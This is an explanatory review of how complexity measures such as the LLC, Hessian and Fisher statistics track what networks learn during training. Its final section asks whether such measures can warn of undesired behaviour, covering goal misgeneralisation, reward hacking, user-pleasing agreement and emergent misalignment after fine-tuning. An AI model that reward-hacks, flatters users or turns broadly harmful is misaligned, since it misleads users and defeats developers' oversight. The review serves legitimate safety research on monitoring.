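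The data-refined version also led to a correct prediction. On ordinary text, the model's two induction heads had almost the same LLC at the end of training, but on code one had a much higher value than the other. This suggested that the head with the higher value had specialised in patterns common in code. When Wang and colleagues disabled each head and looked at which predictions worsened most, that head mattered more for repeated punctuation and special characters.

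Their most interesting result concerns a previously undescribed mechanism involving multigrams, which are common token sequences, sometimes with other tokens in between, such as an opening bracket and its closing partner. To measure how much each head had learned about simple multigrams, the researchers computed the loss on a one-layer model's text predictions, since such a model can't learn more complex multigrams. From about LM3, the estimates for the first-layer multigram heads fell relative to those on ordinary text. This was surprising because disabling these heads still mainly harmed multigram predictions.

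Wang and colleagues proposed that the first-layer heads were losing some of their simple multigrams and starting to pass information to second-layer heads. They tested this on a second-layer head that matches brackets. Cutting off its input from the first-layer multigram heads began to raise the loss on nested brackets at about the predicted time, but the effect on unnested brackets was small by the end of training. The connections between the two groups of heads also strengthened together during LM4. The researchers call the combination the multigram circuit.

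Here, an unexpected change in a complexity curve led researchers to a new mechanism, which they then confirmed by other methods. This is close to the most valuable use of complexity measures, although the researchers chose the data with a particular hypothesis in mind. The result also comes from a very small model whose true refined LLCs are unknown. Wang and colleagues expect the estimates to rank the heads correctly but can't guarantee that the values are accurate.

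### Abilities that appear and then fade

A network can also learn a general method and later abandon it. Carroll and colleagues studied this in regression transformers with 2.65 million parameters. As in the earlier regression task, the model had to infer hidden weights from a sequence of pairs, but these weights now came from a fixed set of M possibilities, called tasks. This allows two strategies:

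- **Ridge regression** estimates the weights directly from the pairs and also works on tasks outside the training set.
- **The memorising strategy** compares the pairs with the M known tasks and averages those tasks, giving more weight to the ones that fit best. It is more accurate on the training tasks but fails on new ones.

Models trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved to the memorising strategy. Their loss on new tasks fell and later rose, while they continued to specialise in the training tasks. Models trained on 362 or more tasks stayed with ridge regression until the end of training, and those trained on 182 and 256 tasks finished between the two strategies. Testing only the final checkpoint would therefore miss the general ability that some models had in the middle of training.

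Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade-off between loss and complexity in the free energy formula. Ridge regression has a higher loss on the training tasks but can have a lower LLC, so training may favour it at first and then favour the memorising strategy as accuracy becomes more important. As M grows, the memorising strategy has to store more tasks, and its advantage in loss shrinks. The LLC estimates agree with this account. Among models that ended with the memorising strategy, the estimate increased with M and rose above the value for ridge regression at about the same M at which ridge regression began to appear temporarily.

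These estimates come only from fully trained models, and the ridge value comes from models trained on many tasks. The experiment therefore supports an explanation of why the ability fades, but does not show that an LLC curve would reveal when it fades. Contrary to the prediction, the estimate for the memorising models stopped rising above M = 32, perhaps because they had only partly learned the strategy. The Bayesian theory also cannot explain why models trained on many tasks never stop using ridge regression, since it predicts that models should eventually adopt a more accurate solution, however complex it is.

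If the explanation is correct, a model's LLC should rise as it loses its ability to solve new tasks. In the regression model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the estimated LLC fell as the model lost its ability to handle large inputs. We therefore can't tell from the direction of a change in the LLC whether a network is becoming more or less general.

### Sharp changes made of gradual ones

Matching jumps in ability with jumps in complexity assumes that the underlying mechanism also changes abruptly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2024) tested this with two-layer transformers. Each input showed two images with randomly assigned labels, followed by a third image of the same class as one of the first two. The model had to give the matching label. It guessed between the two labels for a long time, with 50% accuracy, and then improved suddenly to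 99.99%.

All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour, and their contributions roughly added up. The strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy on the task. With that head removed from the trained network, the other seven together also reached about 98%. In separate runs with only one active second-layer head, each head eventually learned the task, though more slowly than the full network.

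To find out what caused the jump, Singh and colleagues held parts of the network's internal activity at chosen values throughout training and let the rest develop. They found three smaller circuits that each developed smoothly, including one that copies the label to the output. The interaction between these circuits may explain the sudden improvement. If success depends on the product of the circuits' strengths, it can jump while each strength rises steadily, as in the earlier example of ten-digit answers.

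An accurate complexity measure could therefore rise smoothly while accuracy jumps, and a test based only on simultaneous jumps would count this as a miss. Redundant heads add structure after the network can already do the task, so the complexity curve might also keep rising without a new ability.

### Larger language models

By late 2026, researchers had extended LLC estimation to models with billions of parameters. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* estimates the LLC at several published checkpoints of the Pythia language models, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters in the study. It compares these estimates with how much compression the models can tolerate, for example how coarsely one can round their parameters before the loss rises by a set amount. This is a useful test of the LLC as a measure of complexity, but it doesn't show whether changes in the estimate coincide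 with new abilities.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) compares changes in the estimate with the development of one skill, choosing the right closing bracket in a nested sequence. The study used all 154 published checkpoints of Pythia-1B. The skill developed gradually and remained incomplete, with a final accuracy of 59.5% for four types of bracket. In most errors, the model predicted another opening bracket, which was often also a legal continuation. The paper also mentions work that applied the LLC and related methods to a reward model with 9 billion parameters.

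The researchers first identified a five-stage bracket circuit by changing parts of the network and measuring the effect on its predictions. They then measured the geometry around each of the model's 144 components (its attention heads and the other processing blocks in its layers). Their work avoids a weakness of the earlier stage study because they identified the circuit without using the geometry.

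The usual sampler worked poorly at this scale. With the standard strength of localisation, which pulls samples back towards the checkpoint, it moved parameters by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent this left samples that reflected little besides that pull. Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their measurements to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same. They also replaced the usual loss with the difference between the changed model's predictions and the checkpoint's own. This makes every checkpoint an exact minimum, which removes the error that arises when the loss slopes at the checkpoint. The resulting estimate measures how tightly the model's current predictions constrain its parameters, whether or not those predictions are correct.

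Most of the comparison used the Fisher matrix, which determines the part of the LLC estimate that comes from ordinary curvature. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the matrix's trace had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the components' effects on bracket matching, and a second set of inputs gave a similar result. But much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model. If every component changes quickly in one part of training and slowly in another, the two measurements can correlate without showing which component is learning the skill.

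A count of constrained directions, which is closer to what the LLC measures, was more specific to individual components. Across the whole model, the count changed along with the components' effects on bracket matching. But when a component already in the circuit became more important, the count did not track the increase.

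## Do Hessian, Fisher and information-criterion measures detect the same changes?

Hoogland and colleagues made a direct comparison on the regression transformer from the previous section. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* includes curves of the model's Hessian trace and largest eigenvalues, computed over a batch of 1,024 samples, for the same training run as the LLC curve. The curves agree in some parts of training and move in opposite directions in others:

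| Training steps (approximate) | Estimated LLC | Hessian trace and largest eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–20,000 | rises | rise |
| 20,000–40,000 | rises | fall |
| 40,000–120,000 | falls | fall |
| from 120,000 | keeps falling | start to rise |

The Hessian curves showed only one of the four stage boundaries that the researchers had found with the LLC. The researchers attribute this to the steepest directions, which dominate both Hessian statistics. A quadratic direction contributes at most about 1/2 to the LLC estimate, however steep it is.

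The Hessian trace can fall while the estimated LLC rises. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 and twenty others are flat. Training then halves the first curvature to 50 and raises each of the others to 1. The trace falls from 100 to 70, but with the regression model's sampler settings, the estimated LLC rises from 0.5 to 8.8 because the data now constrain 21 directions instead of one.

The result is partly circular, because the researchers used the LLC to set the boundaries that were then missing from the Hessian curves. If they had divided training at the turning points of the Hessian trace, the LLC would have missed some of those. A fair comparison needs changes in behaviour dated without using either curve. One such change favours the Hessian. At about step 23,000, the regression model stopped improving on the later pairs in each sequence. The LLC curve has no boundary there,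 but the Hessian curves turned downwards at around step 20,000. This single match was found after the fact and may well be a coincidence, but several of the LLC's matches have the same weakness.

The trace and the largest eigenvalues also represent the classical measures poorly. The comparison leaves out the eigenvalue sum, which counts directions by how firmly the data determine them and limits each direction's contribution just as the LLC estimate does. In the example above, this sum would rise from 1.0 to 17.7, exactly twice the LLC estimate. The comparison therefore shows that the LLC differs from a measure of the steepest curvatures, but not that it reveals changes a good curvature-based count would miss.

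Hoogland and colleagues add that LLC estimation scales better, since the computation it requires seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, while the size of the full Hessian grows with the square. For the regression model's 50,000 parameters, the Hessian has 2.5 billion entries. However, standard programs can estimate its trace or largest eigenvalue without constructing the whole matrix. They multiply the Hessian by a series of vectors, and each multiplication takes only a few times as much computation as a gradient.

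### Counting circuits in modular addition

The LLC has a clearer advantage in the 2023 experiments on modular addition. The estimated LLC was nearly the same for networks that had learned different numbers of circuits, whereas a count based on Hessian eigenvalues tends to overestimate the networks' complexity.

The number of constrained directions depends on which directions we treat as free. If a direction is free only when every circuit survives the change, the number grows in proportion to the number of circuits, because each one adds more constrained directions. If a direction is free whenever some other circuit can still give the right answer, every direction is free and the number is zero. The estimated LLC followed neither pattern. However, the researchers argued this from theory, not from eigenvalue counts for the same networks.

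Whether the Hessian count is wrong here depends on its purpose. A spare circuit adds no new function, so a measure meant to detect new functions should ignore it. Someone tracking changes in mechanism might prefer the Hessian count, which grows with the spare circuit. The LLC estimates did not accurately count a single circuit either. They rose with p, the number at which the addition wraps around, about twice as fast as theory predicts for one circuit, possibly because the sampler was exploring solutions that use at least two.

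### Fisher information and intrinsic dimension as a model learns syntax

The best evidence for the older measures comes from an experiment that dated the changes independently of those measures. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a 12-layer language model that learns by filling in hidden words, from three random seeds. They tracked one internal structure and one ability, scoring each separately. (This is a different group from Chen, Lau and colleagues, who studied superposition.)

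The structure is a set of attention heads that link words to their grammatical neighbours. In the phrase "builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another might link it to "builds". The researchers scored these links against sentences with known grammatical structure. They measured the ability with BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair only one sentence is acceptable, for example "These patients do respect themselves" rather than "These patients do respect himself". The model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score.

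They dated each change by the point where the curve bends upwards most sharply. For a score f and a fixed interval Δ, this is the step t with the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

If a score goes from 30 to 31 and then to 45, the value at the middle checkpoint is the second increase minus the first, or 14 − 1 = 13. The heads appeared abruptly, and the grammatical ability improved just as abruptly soon afterwards. Both changes happened around a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and both remained abrupt when the researchers replaced the pass/fail scores with continuous ones.

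The order alone doesn't prove that the ability depends on the heads. Among 25 published BERT models that differ only in their seeds, those whose heads tracked grammatical links better did not score better on BLiMP. So Chen and colleagues also trained models with a penalty on attention between grammatical neighbours. Neither jump was clear in these models, and the penalty prevented the more complex grammatical abilities from developing.

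Two complexity measures changed between the two dates. The first was the intrinsic dimension of the model's embeddings, the lists of 768 numbers it uses to represent sentences internally. Embeddings can lie close to a curved surface with far fewer than 768 dimensions. The TwoNN method estimates that surface's dimension from the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. If points spread evenly along a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. On a flat surface it is typically 1.41 times as far, and in ten dimensions only 1.07 times.

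The intrinsic dimension fell during most of training, and fell steeply just before the heads appeared. It rose between the appearance of the heads and the jump in grammatical ability, then fell again. The second measure, an approximation of the Fisher information, also rose sharply while the heads were forming. It stopped rising abruptly when the grammatical ability appeared, and then slowly declined. The size of the weights was less informative because it rose throughout training, though it began to rise faster when the grammatical ability appeared.

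Both measures detected this change, but the Fisher result is less independent of the loss than it looks. Chen and colleagues approximated Fisher information by the squared length of the average loss gradient, whereas the trace of the usual empirical Fisher matrix averages the squared lengths of individual examples' gradients. If two examples have gradients of 3 and −3, the average of the squares is 9, but the square of the average is 0. In plain gradient descent, a small step lowers the loss by about the learning rate times the squared length of the average gradient, so this quantity has to be large when the loss drops steeply. BERT's optimiser rescales the gradients, which weakens the connection, but part of the spike may simply reflect the drop already visible in the loss.

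The intrinsic dimension doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't measure the loss landscape, and it depends on which input sentences the researcher chooses. The complexity curves are for normally trained models. Curves for the models with the attention penalty would make a good control, because a measure that tracks the learning of syntax should not show the same rise in those models.

Later results for larger models fit this picture but are less specific. The geometry of language models' internal representations goes through three consistent phases during training instead of changing smoothly. In the previous section's bracket-matching study of Pythia-1B, much of the Fisher trace's correlation with the skill came from a trend shared by the whole model.

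### Compressed size during grokking

Another approach is to measure how small a file the parameters can be compressed into. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, start from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A very short program can print a million ones, but no program that prints a million random digits is much shorter than the digits themselves. No algorithm can compute this length in general, but a compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that produces the original file, so their combined size is an upper bound.

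Compressing the raw parameters works badly because they contain a lot of noise from the random starting values and from training. The researchers therefore simplify the network first by replacing weight matrices with lower-rank ones and rounding the remaining numbers to a grid. A search program tries different combinations of rank and rounding, keeps only those that change the loss by less than a tolerance ε, and compresses each of these with bzip2. The complexity measure is the size of the smallest resulting file.

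Small transformers were trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of the possible pairs. When the networks were trained with regularisation, their compressed size rose during memorisation, peaked, and fell as they generalised. The pattern was the same for several values of ε. Networks without regularisation memorised the training data but never generalised, and their compressed size tended to stay high.

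The networks that never generalise provide a control that the LLC experiments on modular addition lacked, but the researchers also trained the two groups differently. The regularised networks had weight decay, random noise added to the weights, and a penalty on the effective rank of the weight matrices. The noise makes parameters easier to round and the penalty makes matrices easier to replace with low-rank ones, both of which make the compressed file smaller. Some of the fall in file size might therefore have happened without any generalisation. A cleaner test would compare seeds that generalise with seeds that don't under the same regularisation.

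A flat compression curve may mean only that the compression method is too crude. When DeMoss and colleagues used rounding without the low-rank step, the files were about twice as large. The rise and fall in file size remained in networks with the full regularisation, but disappeared for addition and subtraction in networks with weight decay alone. With bzip2 on its own, the curve was almost flat, with a slight dip around the time of generalisation.

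The tolerance in the main results, ε = 1, is also loose for a network whose training loss is close to zero. A loss of 1 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 37%. That is far better than guessing among 113 answers, but the measured file can describe a considerably worse network than the one at the checkpoint.

### Compressibility and the LLC in Pythia

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* connects compression to the LLC. The argument is that a low LLC leaves a larger region of good parameters around the solution, so a coarser grid still has a point inside it. For a model with d parameters and a permitted loss increase of ε, this gives approximately

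bits per parameter = (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε).

To test the connection, the researchers rounded each parameter to the nearest of a limited set of evenly spaced values and found how few values they could use before the model's loss rose by 0.5. Across a large range of Pythia checkpoints, this number increased almost linearly with the estimated LLC. The linear fits had an R² of about 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

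This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities rise during training and any two steadily rising curves are highly correlated. The critical number looks much the same when plotted against the training step. The fits also leave out some checkpoints, and the study stops at step 90,000 because later checkpoints seemed unstable. A stronger test would check whether an unusually large rise in one quantity between neighbouring checkpoints coincides with an unusually large rise in the other.

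The formula's predictions don't match the measurements in size either. The LLC estimates for these models are in the hundreds. For a model with a billion parameters, an LLC of 500 and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 0.0000005 bits per parameter, but even choosing between two values takes one bit. Exact agreement would be surprising, because the argument leaves out constants and considers only the volume of the region, not its shape. The researchers also regard their LLC values as unrealistic for such large networks. The results support the ranking of checkpoints much more than the values.

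Other ways of damaging the models gave less regular results. Low-rank compression mostly agreed with the LLC, but levelled off late in training for the largest model (6.9 billion parameters). Adding noise proportional to each parameter's size also agreed with the LLC. Adding noise of a fixed size gave more complicated results, probably because the parameters grew during training. Removing attention heads produced curves too rugged to compare.

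In all but the smallest models, the LLC estimate rose smoothly, so it had no plateaus that could mark the boundaries between stages. This may be the most important result for anyone hoping to find new abilities. Each estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end data-centre processor.

### Losses that fluctuate together

Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2026), propose a signal that needs no sampler. They call it the 2-datapoint reduced density matrix, after a tool from quantum chemistry. The version that takes the least computation works as follows:

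1. Choose a fixed set of probe examples.
2. At regular intervals during training, record the loss on each one.
3. Over a sliding window of recent recordings, compute the covariance between the losses of every pair of examples.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix.

The idea is that a new skill affects many examples at once. When training starts to move the parameters in a direction that controls the skill, the losses on those examples should begin to fluctuate together, perhaps before their average falls noticeably.

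Two numbers summarise the eigenvalues. The spectral heat capacity is their variance, which is high when a few shared fluctuations dominate. The participation ratio is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares, and it gives roughly the number of independent fluctuations. With four probe examples, each with a loss variance of 1, the possibilities include:

| How the four losses fluctuate | Eigenvalues | Heat capacity | Participation ratio |
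|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| In two linked pairs | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All together | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |

Hennick and Corlouer prove that the heat capacity gives early warning of second-order phase transitions. Before such a transition, the valley that holds the system in place gradually flattens. If the curvature falls to a quarter of its original value, the system takes four times as long to recover from a disturbance and the variance of its fluctuations quadruples. Ecologists and climate scientists look for the same effect, called critical slowing down, before an ecosystem or climate system tips.

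In a first-order transition, the system moves from one basin to another without either becoming flatter, so there may be no such warning. The competition between two basins described earlier is a transition of this kind, so the proof doesn't cover the account of learning that motivated the LLC experiments.

The researchers tested the signals on deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment, where narrow fine-tuning makes a language model broadly harmful (the next section covers this). Earlier work had already described the transitions in all four cases, so the researchers knew where to look. Such tests can show that a signal comes early, but measuring its false alarm rate requires runs without a transition.

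False alarms seem quite possible. If every loss fluctuates twice as much, perhaps because of a higher learning rate, the heat capacity rises sixteenfold while the participation ratio stays the same. Losses that all fall steadily within the window also have high covariances, so gradual learning could be mistaken for an approaching sudden change. A new skill can also go undetected if none of the probe examples depends on it, because the matrix then contains no trace of it. This is a serious limitation for finding functions that nobody thought to test for, although a large and varied probe set would help.

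*Feature Lottery?* (2026) gives reason for caution about claims of early warning. It uses a different signal, a ratio that compares the state of a network's internal representation with a critical value. The experiments disturbed DINO, a method of training image models without labels, after two epochs of normal training. In one test, the researchers removed the moving average that stabilises the method, and the logarithm of the ratio rose from 6.22 to 8.12 within a single batch. In another, they switched to very small batches. After 25 batches, the logarithm was 6.98, compared with 6.48 in normal training, while the difference in training loss was within ordinary noise.

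But the researchers chose the warning thresholds afterwards and ran only one seed per condition. The signal also didn't show whether the change was good or bad. With small batches, the early difference came before the model got better at grouping images. The researchers say detection times need to be tested on many seeds before anyone relies on them.

### Information criteria along a training run

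Published comparisons provide much less evidence about information criteria. The AIC and BIC penalties can't track changes during training because they stay the same throughout a run. WAIC's variance term and Takeuchi's penalty can change, but Nakai and colleagues compared these criteria across finished image classifiers, each trained for 100 epochs. They varied one training setting at a time and checked whether each measure ranked the resulting networks by how much accuracy they lost on new images. This tests whether a criterion can help choose between finished networks, but they didn't test whether it changes when a single network learns something.

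WAIC's variance term would be worth plotting, but it would be hard to compute at every checkpoint because, like Takio and Suzuki's estimator, it needs samples from the ordinary posterior. The density matrix provides a similar quantity. Its diagonal entries are the variances of individual examples' losses, and when the loss is a negative log probability, their sum has the same form as WAIC's functional variance. However, WAIC computes the variances over a Bayesian posterior around the solution, while the density matrix computes them over the training path, so any steady improvement within the window adds to the variance.

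### The measures side by side

The table below also compares how the measures respond to reparametrisation, which means describing the same networks with different coordinates. For example, replacing a parameter w with u = w/10 turns the loss w² into 100u², which raises its curvature a hundredfold without changing any network. The exact LLC is 1/2 in both cases, but the estimated LLC can change because the sampler's noise and its pull towards the checkpoint depend on the coordinates.

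| Measure | What it can detect | Cost | Same after reparametrisation? | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC and BIC penalties | Differences in model size | Almost none | Yes | Constant during training |
| Hessian trace, largest eigenvalue | Changes in the steepest directions | Moderate, without the full matrix | No | Showed one of four LLC boundaries; weight decay can change it while the function stays the same |
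| Eigenvalue sum | Number of firmly determined directions | High for large networks | No | Depends on the regulariser; counts spare circuits |
| Squared gradient length, as a stand-in for Fisher information | Rapid learning, as in BERT's syntax phase | Low | No | Closely related to the speed at which the loss falls |
| Intrinsic dimension of embeddings | Changes in internal representations | Low | Yes, if the embeddings stay the same | Depends on the chosen inputs; does not measure the loss |
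| Takeuchi's penalty | Changes in gradient noise relative to curvature | Very high if exact, moderate if diagonal | Yes in exact form, if the inverse exists; no with damping | Needs an inverse that singular models lack; little evidence along a run |
| WAIC's variance term | How much predictions vary across the posterior | High, needs posterior samples | Yes, if the prior changes with the coordinates | Hard to sample; little evidence along a run |
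| Estimated LLC | Changes in degeneracy, including some that the loss hides | High; 3.5 H200 hours per checkpoint at 6.9 billion parameters | Exact value yes, estimate no | Slope and sampler errors; can drift when nothing new appears |
| Compressed size | Memorisation, then simplification during grokking | Moderate to high, needs a search at each checkpoint | No | Crude compression hides the pattern; regularisation can lower it directly |
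| Tolerance for rounding | Overall growth in complexity | Moderate, needs repeated loss tests | No | Rises steadily with training; depends on parameter scale |
| Density-matrix heat capacity | Losses that begin to fluctuate together | Low, needs only losses on probe examples | Only if the training path stays the same | Depends on the probe set; larger fluctuations or steady learning can raise it |

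## Can complexity measures warn that a model is learning undesired behaviour?

A complexity measure reduces a network to a single number, which doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. Suppose we fine-tune a medical chatbot until it recommends the wrong drug wherever it used to recommend the right one. If the two versions are equally complex, a perfect measure gives them the same value, as it does for the slopes 6 and −6 in the two-parameter model.

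When the measure does change, the direction of the change does not reliably show whether the model is learning undesired behaviour. Undesired behaviour can be simpler than the behaviour the developer wanted. For instance, agreeing with whatever the user believes is probably simpler than working out the answer. The regression transformer lost some of its robustness while its estimated LLC was falling.

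A harmful change can also be too small to notice next to everything else the model is learning. Suppose a new harmful behaviour constrains 20 directions that used to be flat, each with a curvature of 46 when we compute the loss only on inputs that bring out the behaviour. With the sampler settings that Hoogland and colleagues used for their language model, the estimated LLC on those inputs rises by 9.1. If the same inputs make up 0.1% of a broader dataset, each curvature shrinks to 0.046 and the estimate on that dataset rises by only 0.1. By comparison, the estimate for their language model rose by 26 in its first 900 steps just from learning which tokens follow which.

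### An agent that learns the wrong goal first

The most direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network chooses actions and learns from rewards. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss with regret, which is how much less reward the agent's policy earns on average than the best possible policy. The paper proves a version of the free energy formula for regret, under conditions that hold when, for example, the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy.

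Their agent is a mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. It earns more for reaching the cheese in fewer steps. In the main experiment, the cheese is always in the top-left corner in 40% of the episodes and at a random position in the rest. The researchers estimated the LLC in 25 training runs with different seeds, most of which went through three policies:

| Policy | Average estimated LLC | Standard deviation |
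|---|---|---|
| Move up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| Head for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Head for the cheese, wherever it is | 329 | 85 |

At each switch, regret dropped sharply and the LLC estimate jumped. Elliott and colleagues dated the switches by comparing the agent's action probabilities with each ideal policy, so the dates don't depend on the LLC. This makes the match more convincing than the one in the language model, where the LLC curve set the boundaries. The size of the weights, by contrast, rose smoothly throughout. The ratio between the jump in the estimate and the drop in regret differed from one switch to the next, so the estimate wasn't just a rescaled copy of the regret.

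However, the estimate also drifted down late in every run, when the agent was already heading straight for the cheese and its policy was barely changing. The researchers attribute the drift to the agent learning simpler representations of the same policy. The drift would be a false alarm for someone watching for new behaviour.

If the designer wanted a mouse that looks for cheese, the corner-seeking policy is the undesired one, and its LLC is less than half that of the cheese-seeking policy. An alarm triggered by rising complexity would therefore go off as the agent learned the right goal. If the cheese is in the corner in every training episode, the agent learns to seek the corner and never learns to seek the cheese, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Its complexity curve would then level off, and an observer who had never measured a cheese-seeking agent would have no reason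 to think that an LLC of 126 was too low.

The competition between two basins described earlier may explain why the wrong goal can last, if regret replaces loss and episodes replace data points. The average LLCs of the two policies differ by about 203. If corner-seeking adds 0.01 to average regret, the posterior starts to favour the policy with lower regret at about 250,000 episodes. If it adds only 0.001, perhaps because the training episodes rarely distinguish the two goals, the switch happens at about 3 million. These figures are only illustrative, since they describe a Bayesian posterior rather than gradient descent.

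Elliott and colleagues also ran a test close to what a safety monitor would have to do. They re-estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking policies are both optimal, so ordinary performance tests can't distinguish them. The switch between the policies was still often visible as a spike in the estimate or a sudden change in its slope.

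This is the most encouraging result in the area, because it suggests that the geometry on familiar inputs can reveal a change in what the agent would do on unfamiliar ones. The slope error is also less of a worry than usual, since regret can't fall below zero, so a checkpoint with zero regret is at a minimum. But the estimates varied much more within and between runs than on the full mixture of episodes, and the researchers don't report how many switches they would have missed or how many spikes occurred without a switch. They also knew when each switch had happened. The hidden change here was an improvement, and a spike would look the same if the agent had moved to a worse goal.

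Elliott and colleagues argue that the same preference for simple solutions could encourage reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it. For example, a reward model trained on human preferences might learn to favour longer answers because length is simpler to judge than quality. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not measure the LLC of such a model.

### Two rules that fit the same data

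In the gridworld, regret eventually separated the two goals. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) studied a case where the training loss never separates two rules, because both fit the training data perfectly. They trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested. The Nested rule checks the nesting itself, while Equal-Count only checks whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

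| String | Nested | Equal-Count | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | accepts | accepts | yes |
| ((() | rejects | rejects | yes |
|)( | rejects | accepts | no |

Accuracy on strings of the third kind shows which rule a model has learned. It is close to 100% for models that learned Nested and close to zero for models that learned Equal-Count.

Since both rules have a training loss of zero, the free energy favours the one with the lower LLC. A difference of 1 in LLC multiplies the posterior odds by n, so even a small change in one rule's LLC should matter. Changing the training data changes the LLC, and Wang and Murfet wanted to use this to steer models towards one rule or the other. They call the general approach patterning.

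First they took 30 trained models that ranged from pure Equal-Count to pure Nested. For each training string, they estimated how much each model's LLC would change if that string had more weight in the data. The estimate comes from how the string's loss varies together with the overall loss during sampling, so it doesn't require retraining. Two kinds of string affected the rules differently. "Almost nested" strings would be correct without an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one type and spend much of their length with more closing than opening brackets.

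They then added strings of each kind to the training data and trained 100 new models on each version:

| Added strings | Change in estimated LLC | Average accuracy on the withheld strings |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31% |
| Almost nested | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.4% |
| Almost equal | Fell for both, much more for Nested | 50% |

Both rules classify all of the added strings identically, so the new data didn't directly favour either one. The almost nested strings worked as predicted, and all 100 models learned Equal-Count. The almost equal strings also shifted models toward Nested as intended, but they did so by making Nested simpler, whereas Wang and Murfet had expected them to make Equal-Count more complex. They suggest that the changes to the data were too large for the method, which assumes tiny ones.

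This is better evidence than a correlation between the LLC and behaviour, because the researchers intervened and the outcome changed. But the added strings could also affect training in ways unrelated to the LLC. The models trained on the original data split between the two rules, whereas a posterior would put nearly all its weight on one rule if their LLCs clearly differed. The LLC therefore seems to influence which rule training finds without fully determining it.

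Using the LLC to *detect* the wrong rule would be much harder. Wang and Murfet had finished examples of both rules and a test that separates them. A developer who had such a test could run it instead of measuring the LLC, but without one they would have nothing to compare the LLC value to.

*Patterning* does include a control that many of the earlier experiments lacked. In the small language model, Wang and Murfet removed the training signal from the tokens most closely associated with the induction circuit, and the induction heads almost entirely failed to form. They also tracked a geometric measure, calculated from how each attention head responds to changes in the data. It normally rises as the circuit develops, but it did not rise in those runs. This is reassuring, although they had used the same measure to choose which tokens to suppress.

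### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuned language models provide a more realistic example of undesired behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and the model also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found that it was far from universal among 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Where it occurred, models had on average completed 93% of their learning on the narrow task before the broader misalignment appeared. A complexity curve for the whole model would therefore have mostly reflected learning on the narrow task.

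Most attempts to detect the change during training have used other signals. Turner and colleagues (2025) built deliberately small examples using LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a low-rank matrix to add to them. With rank one, the added matrix is the product of two vectors, A and B, so researchers can follow the direction of each vector through training. To measure a turn at step t, they calculate the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which run from the vector at step t to the vectors five steps earlier and five steps later. If the path is straight, the arrows point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1.

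Turner and colleagues found an abrupt rotation of this kind near the point where misalignment appeared. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) describes this transition as confined to a narrow window of training. It also reports a different timing in work by Arnold and Lörch (2025), where behaviour changed only after the length of the gradient had peaked. Both results come from looking back at runs that researchers already knew would go wrong.

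Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how reliable these signals are. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and repeated the experiment in the opposite order. To measure misalignment, they asked eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another language model grade the answers. The direction turned sharply at about step 200 of the first risky phase, but the misalignment rate didn't change at that point, and the turn didn't recur when the model went back to risky advice. The direction kept oscillating whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient had only one clear peak, at about step 200, which the researchers consider spurious.

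These results weaken the case for using rotation as a general warning sign, though they cover only one model and mainly one dataset. The comparison at step 200 is also imperfect, because the rotation comes from a rank-one adapter and the misalignment rates come from runs with larger adapters.

Rao and colleagues also found that answer length had distorted the behavioural evidence. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to realign the model and make it resist becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, this rapid and lasting realignment largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. Without that check, anyone who looked for a turn in a complexity curve at the time of the apparent realignment would have been trying to explain an effect of answer length.

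Changes in other behaviour can sometimes serve as an early sign, but they can also be false alarms. *Emergent Misalignment*, a study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that tested every checkpoint, found that training on bad medical data increased hallucination 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious answers appeared. Training on bad mathematics data also increased hallucination, but malicious answers never appeared.

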